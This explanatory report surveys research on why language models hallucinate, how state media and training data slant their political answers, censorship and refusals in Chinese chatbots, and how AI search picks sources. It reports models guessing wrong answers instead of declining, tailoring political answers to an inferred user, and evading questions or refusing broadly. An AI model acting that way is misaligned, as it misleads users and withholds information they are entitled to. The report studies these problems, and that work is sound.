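*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. *E* is the number of wrong answers available for each question, which is 364 for birthdays, and *δ* measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability for any learning method.

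Suppose a training set has 100 million birthday statements, covering 20 million people mentioned once each and 4 million better-known people mentioned 20 times each. Because *s* is a share of statements, it is 20%, even though five in six of the people appear only once. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% here, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With only 10,000 statements, however, the third term alone would subtract about 90 points, and the bound would not rule out any error rate.

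A large *δ* would allow a model to avoid these errors. *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the answers it rates as fairly likely (above 1/*E*) and how often those answers occur in text like the training data. Pre-training pushes this difference towards zero, since the model could otherwise improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that said "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would avoid the errors, but its *δ* would be large because it would use the phrase far more often than it appears in the text the model learned from.

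This bound follows from a more general result about telling true statements from false ones. The result uses a test that mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on this test. If it does no better than chance, it gets half the test wrong, and nearly everything it generates on the subject will be false.

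This result also covers mistakes that aren't caused by missing data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes single letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, counts the letters reliably because it spells out the word before answering.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

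The bound assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to each other, that the training data contain no falsehoods, and that people ask about each subject as often as the training data mention it. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the last two assumptions fail. Where the first fails, error rates could be lower, because many facts are partly predictable. For example, a Hungarian surname makes Budapest a reasonable guess for someone's birthplace, but it gives no clue to their birthday.

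Kalai and Vempala's analysis does not cover some of the best-known hallucinations. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, such as the titles of books and articles, which are usually listed on authors' own pages and in several indexes. Yet chatbots became notorious for inventing references, and lawyers who submitted made-up court cases were fined $5,000. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model's weights may not have room for every title along with everything else they must encode. This separate explanation is plausible, but their theorem does not support it. The theorem also does not cover the outdated pension age, because the training data repeat it many times.

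*Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that the 2023 framework counts a statement as a fact if it could appear in the kind of documents the model learned from, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even a correct one the model had deduced. This matters little for birthdays, which a model can't deduce, but more for science or law, where a useful answer often combines known facts in a new way.

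The title of the 2023 paper is also stronger than its result, which applies only to models straight after pre-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would be of little use, but it shows that a system can in principle avoid hallucinating if it leaves some questions unanswered.

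### Rare facts, larger models and search

If the theory is right, models should be less accurate about rarer facts. Kalai and colleagues report that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or thesis title wrong, but no model they tried got Kalai's right. This fits the theory, but one researcher's birthday and thesis are anecdotes. A proper test would sort people, places and events by how often they appear in the training data and compare accuracy at each level. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose training data are secret.

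The evidence on model size is better. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, correlates closely with model size. This supports the idea that smaller models lack room for many of the facts in their training data. Scores have since risen quickly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in the paper *AA-Omniscience* and reported a top accuracy of 39%, shared by Grok 4 and GPT-5. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67%, according to Artificial Analysis.

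More knowledge did not by itself stop models from guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model when it came out in November 2025, but it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it failed to get right. Larger training sets won't necessarily teach models every fact, either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that occur only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. A larger web crawl contains more copies of well-known facts, but also more meeting minutes and obituaries with details that appear nowhere else.

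Retrieval avoids this problem when the search finds even one good page, and it appears to remove most of Gemini 3's errors on short factual questions. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports looking facts up even in a database built entirely from the training data, since the weights may have lost facts that the documents still contain. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or decline to answer.

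### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline, because there are often signs that an answer is unreliable even when it sounds certain. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both theoretical papers reproduce, the pre-trained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, though they matched less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala also cite research that detected invented statements from a model's internal activity or from its replies to further questions.

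Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday it doesn't know has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than the one that declines, just as students score higher by guessing on a multiple-choice exam than by leaving blanks.

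The paper reviews ten popular tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination.

The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that has probability *p* of being right can then expect this score if it answers:

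*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty rises to 9 points, and at 0 there is no penalty, which is the usual way of scoring.

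Some exams for people already work like this, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in each question, so that a single model can answer freely when errors are minor and hold back when they are serious. They also want the main tests that companies compete on to use this scoring. They think a separate hallucination test would do little if every other test still rewarded guessing.

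The arithmetic is correct, but it is harder to show that scoring explains how real models behave. A score on a public test is not the same as the reward a company uses in training, and the paper reports no experiment that trains two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, whose models guess a lot, and the explanation is convenient for the company because it attributes the guessing to leaderboards used across the field. Other developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, and some of their models guess far less.

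### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the October 2026 version of the test, which covers business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and science. According to the firm's methodology page, the test has 3,000 open-ended questions, and each model goes through them once. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

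The rate varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

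GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a rate of 100%. To judge how likely an answer is to be right, a reader also needs to know the model's accuracy.

A hypothetical model gets 60% of questions right. It answers 59% of the rest wrongly and declines the others. Out of 100 questions, it gives 60 right answers and about 24 wrong ones, so about 72% of its answers are right. A second model gets only 50% of questions right but answers just 4% of the rest wrongly. It gives 50 right answers and two wrong ones, so about 96% of its answers are right. The first model gets more questions right, but its answers are wrong about seven times as often as the second's.

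The table gives these two illustrations and the same calculation for real models. The published figures don't separate partial answers from refusals, so the last column leaves both out. For Claude Fable 5.1, the number of wrong answers comes from the firm's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
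|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, frequent guesser | – | 60% | 24% | 16% | 72% |
| Illustration, cautious | – | 50% | 2% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 version | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 version | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 version | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Older version | 50% | 8% | 42% | 87% |
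| GPT-6 Astra | Older version | 63% | 19% | 18% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | Older version | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October version, but its figures imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. So the most accurate model can still be among the most likely to guess.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the older questions and 4% on the new ones a month later. In between, Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy or already public, and corrected ambiguous and faulty ones. The gap between Argon and the OpenAI models appeared on both versions and is too large for the revision to explain. When these results came out, though, Google had released its two Gemini 4 models only to selected users.

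The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. The 72% and 96% are therefore closer to what a reader could expect near the limits of a model's knowledge, where a guess is most likely, and are not estimates for everyday use.

### What declining costs

A model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. The lowest rate on the older version of the test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably has little factual knowledge. Declining to answer is useful only if the model still answers the questions it would get right.

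Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the older questions right and Argon 50%. Per 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon but also about 11 more wrong ones. Their net scores, which subtract one point for each wrong answer, were almost equal at 43 and 42. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. With the three-point penalty for a threshold of 0.75, Argon would score about 27 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra would win by 13 points.

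So which model is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz and will check the answers later is barely harmed by a wrong guess and benefits from the extra right ones. If the model declines to answer the woman choosing her retirement date, she spends a few minutes on the government's website, but a wrong answer could leave her without a pension for months.

Developers can sometimes reduce guessing without giving up right answers. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's accuracy on the test rose from 39% to 63%, while the hallucination rate fell from 81% to 51%. The later model had more knowledge and guessed less often when it lacked an answer. In Google's latest step, from Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy rose by ten points, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 4% to 11%. The net score still improved clearly, from 46 to 54.

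Search can further reduce the downside of caution. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit products with outside tools, because the software can send those tools the questions that the model would otherwise decline. The model's "I don't know" can then trigger a search, and the user may never see that reply.

Incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding wrong guesses another 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and declines the rest, one more guess raises its place in that ranking only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of scoring, but with a threshold stated in the question. These two measures are a small part of the ranking, and a further 10%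 comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of one of the nine tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

A model can also give a less precise answer. "Sometime in the autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful reply about Kalai's birthday, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such replies don't fit properly into the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". AA-Omniscience counts a partial answer as neither a hallucination nor correct, so a model doesn't raise its accuracy score by giving the season when it can't give the date.

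## How does training data slant the answers?

Models tend to guess when few people have written about a subject. Even on subjects with plenty of text, their answers can tilt towards the governments, companies and language communities that publish the most.

The slant begins in pre-training. Suppose nine in ten Chinese web pages about a Communist Party congress describe it in the party's own phrases. The model predicts those pages best if it gives the phrases a high probability, so it will tend to use them when asked about the congress. Repetition strengthens the effect, because models memorise text that appears often in their training data. A filter that removes duplicate documents may miss this repetition when a thousand otherwise different pages share one paragraph.

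A slant can change the facts in an answer, which facts it includes, or only its tone. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) looked mainly at tone. They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. Answers in English, French and Spanish were relatively favourable towards people known for supporting human rights and equality, while answers in Russian were more critical of the West.

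The developer's home region mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of language. Russia's YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may make up a large share of its training data, and its developer also has to obey Russian law. Either the data or the law could explain a pro-Russian answer.

### From state media to a chatbot's answer

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of training data. They tested whether a government that controls its country's media also influences foreign models it has no power over. Five of their six studies concern China, where researchers can trace many news articles back to government scripts.

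The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its roughly 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. They counted a match when two texts shared many five-word sequences. More than 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, matched.

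Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was much higher, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. For documents about football and the weather, it was close to the overall 1.64%. The overall figure therefore understates how much state text a model learns from on the subjects the state cares about most.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is uneven because it includes copies of state text from anywhere on the web, but Wikipedia's text only from Wikipedia's own site. When they also counted copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites, state text was 12 times as common.

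Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the state's text. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing spreads through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it is hard to distinguish from other text. State outlets also rarely charge readers, while many independent newspapers have put their articles behind paywalls or are suing to keep them out of training data.

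The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training data, so the second study tested for memorised text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words. The models produced a near copy of the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. "Near copy" was defined fairly loosely, as almost 40% of the ending could differ, but the definition was the same for both sets. This is good evidence that the models learned from state text, but it doesn't show that the text affects their answers about politics.

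### What the experiments can prove

The third study is the only direct test of cause and effect, because the researchers changed a model's training data themselves. They used Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had learned from very little Chinese text. They continued pre-training separate copies on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web text. Every copy then received the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

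After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference. The two other collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the shift therefore probably comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, perhaps because people write more warmly about their own country. But that can't explain why scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events.

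The effect could change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, and so did the version trained on 64,000 web documents. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is not an autocracy but a democracy.

The experiment probably exaggerates what the same text would do to a commercial model. The new articles came last in Llama 2's training, and later text tends to influence a model's weights more. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism, and say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

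The retrained Llama 2 shifted most when the question was in Chinese or in a language with a similar script, such as Japanese. If commercial models had absorbed the same material, their answers should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. The researchers asked it the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they judged it more favourable 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give.

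The 75.3% measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable by any margin, so one warmer adjective could decide a comparison. The study shows that changing the language of the question changes the answer, but it can't show whether the cause is state media, the censorship of critics or ordinary patriotism in Chinese text.

Greater capability evidently did not remove the slant. AI models judged the Chinese answer more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

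A fifth study found the same pattern with real people's questions about Xi or the Communist Party, including 822 from ChatGPT users. It also found that when Chinese-speaking users raised politics with ChatGPT, half of their requests were for text such as school essays and work documents, and only 30% sought information or opinions. Some of the slanted text may therefore reach readers who never asked a chatbot anything.

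The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave answers more favourable to the country in its national language than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

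This last result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ in wealth, in how much of their text is online and in how people write about authority, and any of these might contribute. The researchers did rule out that some languages produce more positive answers in general, because the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages.

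Settling the matter would require training a large commercial model twice, once with state media and once without, which would be extremely expensive. Waight and colleagues instead argue that state influence best explains all six results taken together. Their argument is convincing for China, where they traced each step, but for the other countries they have evidence only for the last step.

The same mechanism can carry harmless information. In a small additional test with 41 national vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also influence models, especially when a language is spoken mainly in one country.

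### The same tests on current models

The main results come from older models, and the research assistants judged answers that GPT-3.5 gave in November 2023. Messing, one of the paper's authors, has since built a site that repeats the memorisation test and the language comparisons on current models. Across 38 countries, answers tended to be more pro-government where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model tested still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, from both state media and the general web.

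The replication did not include the training experiment, so the evidence on cause still comes from two generations of Llama.

Messing's results also show a weakness in testing for bias only by comparing a model's answers across languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both Chinese and English, and it used party slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English. A comparison between the two languages would miss a slant that is equally strong in both.

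### Do the facts change as well?

Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were accurate. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, an audit for NewsGuard, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested accuracy by putting ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts to 11 chatbots, in English and in Mandarin. They asked about each claim once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones.

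Lin and Blachez also counted stock phrases used by Chinese officials, such as the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. These appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. Asking in Mandarin rather than English therefore changed the wording of the answers more than the facts in them.

The subject affected accuracy more than the language did. Chatbots repeated 35% of the false claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little local news from Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap.

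Ten claims are too few to compare individual chatbots. Each chatbot answered 20 of these questions per language, so the widest gap, Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

Training data are only part of the cause. In English, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it said the story was true and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, so at least some of that error came from retrieval.

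### Refusals in Chinese chatbots

Chinese developers also work under regulations from August 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and regulators check how it responds to sensitive questions.

In NewsGuard's next audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones (Lin and Blachez, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, 2026). The Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%, according to Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). If all those refusals count as failures, they account for about four fifths of the gap in failure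 rates.

If refusals don't count as failures, the Chinese chatbots failed on 29% of all questions and the Western ones on 23.5%. These rates understate the remaining gap, because a chatbot can't get a question wrong if it refuses to answer. Of the questions they answered, the Chinese chatbots failed on about 38% and the Western ones on about 24%. DeepSeek, for instance, wrongly confirmed that China had blockaded four Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025.

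Slant from training data is hard to spot because it comes in an ordinary, fluent answer. Censorship can be hard to spot too, unless the model refuses outright and readers know to look elsewhere. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which the model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades the question. Pan and Xu found both when they put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. One Chinese model described internet censorship as lawful management and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Another identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

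When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and about 60% of them, while no Western model refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu reasoned that if training data were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, and that gap shrank on 30 questions about topics the Chinese government allows people to discuss.

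ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one that predated the 2023 rules. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the difference instead, and that their comparison can't prove a cause. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that three Chinese chatbots gave nearly the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

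Another way to detect censorship is to ask about similar events in different countries. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired 32 questions on subjects sensitive in China with Western parallels, such as the Tiananmen killings with the shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of the 32, at least one Chinese model censored its answer about China but not the parallel one. This is a lenient standard, since one model out of several was enough. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gives separate refusal rates for four newer models, which answered requests in English:

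| Model | Refused requests about China | Refused requests about other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

Doubao refused most requests about other countries too, so some of its refusals probably come from general caution. The difference for the other three is too large for general caution to explain.

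These rates don't apply to everyday questions. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused to answer finance questions in only 18 of 23,736 attempts. But all three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

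Some of this filtering happens outside the model, in the hosting company's software, so the same model can refuse a question through one provider and answer it through another. Some of it is in the model's weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to other models that learn from its output. A Western company that downloads a Chinese model therefore can't assume that the model is free of censorship.

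Western models have related gaps. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a Meta Oversight Board study in which Claude agreed to make a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one about the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. Post-training may have made Claude cautious about criticism that is illegal in some countries, or such criticism may be rare in its training data. Direct regulation is an unlikely reason, since Beijing doesn't license Claude.

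### Do Western chatbots lean left?

Researchers studying American and European politics have mostly looked for a left or right lean in chatbots' answers, and until recently they mostly used questionnaires. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbot models, and most of the results came out left of centre. Five models that had only been through pre-training showed no such lean, but their answers were too incoherent to settle whether the lean comes from the training data or from post-training. Rozado also moved models to chosen positions on the political spectrum with a modest amount of extra training, so a developer can add or reverse a lean the same way.

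Questionnaires poorly reflect how people use chatbots. A score near the centre may not indicate moderation, since *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that a model that ignores the content of the questions also scores near the centre.

A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on three measures when the researchers gave no information about the user. When the user appeared to be a conservative Republican, the answers moved strongly to the right, about eight times as far as they moved left for a left-leaning user. The models that began furthest left moved most, which the researchers take as a sign that models adapt to their audience and have no fixed ideology. But they tested only six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.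 Either way, a conservative who mentions their politics may get a different answer from the one auditors recorded.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests in late 2025 meant to be more realistic. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage, opinions presented as the model's own, and language that inflames the user's view. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the answers more than emotionally charged conservative ones did.

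OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If only 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias. The test also left out answers that use web search, which can add its own slant.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same issue from opposite sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude may have benefited from running with its system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

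The scores also depend somewhat on the grader. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that didn't do what the user had asked.

Both companies were testing their own products, and independent studies have found a stronger lean. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings to answers from leading models. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, though the lean varied by issue. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play, seven of eight models leaned clearly left.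 Grok, the eighth, averaged slightly to the right, but its scores varied so much that the result could be due to chance.

A Swedish study found less of a lean. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes how researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues and compared these with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. The others were usually near the middle. But the Swedish middle is to the left of the American middle on many issues, so the same answers might look left-wing in the United States.

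Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on researchers who asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used its channel for developers and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is fair for everyday answers, but the result suggests that a model can have a strong lean that is hidden when it presents both sides, as it usually does. The models also searched the web, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, so training was not the only influence.

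Most of this evidence concerns tone and which facts are included. The faults OpenAI found most often were opinions, one-sided coverage and charged language, so a reader who checks each fact would miss most of the political slant these studies measured.

### What would a neutral answer be?

The studies disagree partly because they define neutrality differently. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, while Grok models stood out in several others. These results are compatible, since a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one when the prompt doesn't specify a side. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition.

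Treating both sides equally works well for questions of value, such as whether taxes should be higher, but less well where the evidence favours one side. Anthropic wants Claude to stay accurate on every topic, but its grader also checks both answers for evidence of similar strength, which an honest essay for the weaker case may not have.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* instead treats an answer as neutral if people on both sides approve of it about equally. One advantage is that researchers can test this by asking people. But if conservatives disliked an accurate answer about climate change, the easiest way to balance approval would be to make the answer vaguer.

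*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study of online encyclopedias, uses a standard closer to an editor's. A neutral article covers significant views in proportion, does not exaggerate fringe ones, and separates fact from opinion. This standard protects accuracy better, but someone still has to decide which views are significant, and people who distrust universities and newspapers will dispute any decision based on those sources.

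Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral position exists. They compare models without ranking any as less biased, and draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs openly competing views more than it needs neutrality. On that view, several chatbots with different, visible leanings would be better for democracy than one everyone took to be impartial. This would help only people who consult more than one and know which way each leans.

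## How does an AI search tool choose its sources, and do they support what it says?

A model that searches the web can correct an outdated fact or a one-sided view in its memory. But its answer then depends on a few pages the tool picked from billions. Those pages can also be wrong or one-sided, and the answer may not match what they contain.

### Where bias can enter

An AI search tool first rewrites the user's question as a search query, and small differences in wording can lead it to different pages. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites research on systems that choose when to search, which found that rephrasing a question without changing its meaning affected both whether they searched and the quality of their answers.

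An AI search tool can use only the pages that website owners let it use. Grossman and colleagues compared Google Search, AI Overviews and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11,500 queries in December 2025. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, although Search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that controls whether Gemini may learn from a site or cite it. The block doesn't apply to AI Overviews, but they also cited sites that block Google-Extended less often than ordinary search did. Publishers that spend heavily on original reporting have the most reason to block, so a tool may lose access to some of the best pages on a subject.

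A ranking model scores the remaining pages by how well they seem to match the query. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which a common type of ranking model favoured short, superficial documents. In Grossman and colleagues' comparison, AI Overviews cited government and education sites less often than ordinary search results did, and cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often. This benefits Google, but the comparison doesn't show that Google intended it.

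Only a few of the top pages reach the model. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, typically cited three pages when Huang and colleagues tested it with web search. One poor page can therefore make up a third of the evidence.

The pages that reach the model don't contribute equally to its answer. Huang and colleagues split answers into individual claims and had a model estimate how likely each cited page was to support each claim. In AI Overviews, pages from forums and social media scored 22 percentage points below the average for the answers that cited them, while Wikipedia pages scored 5 points above it. A reference list that includes Reddit and Wikipedia can therefore look more varied than the answer is. Long pages also seemed to have more influence than short ones, but much of this came from the scoring method, which used the best-matching passage on each page and so favored pages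 with more passages.

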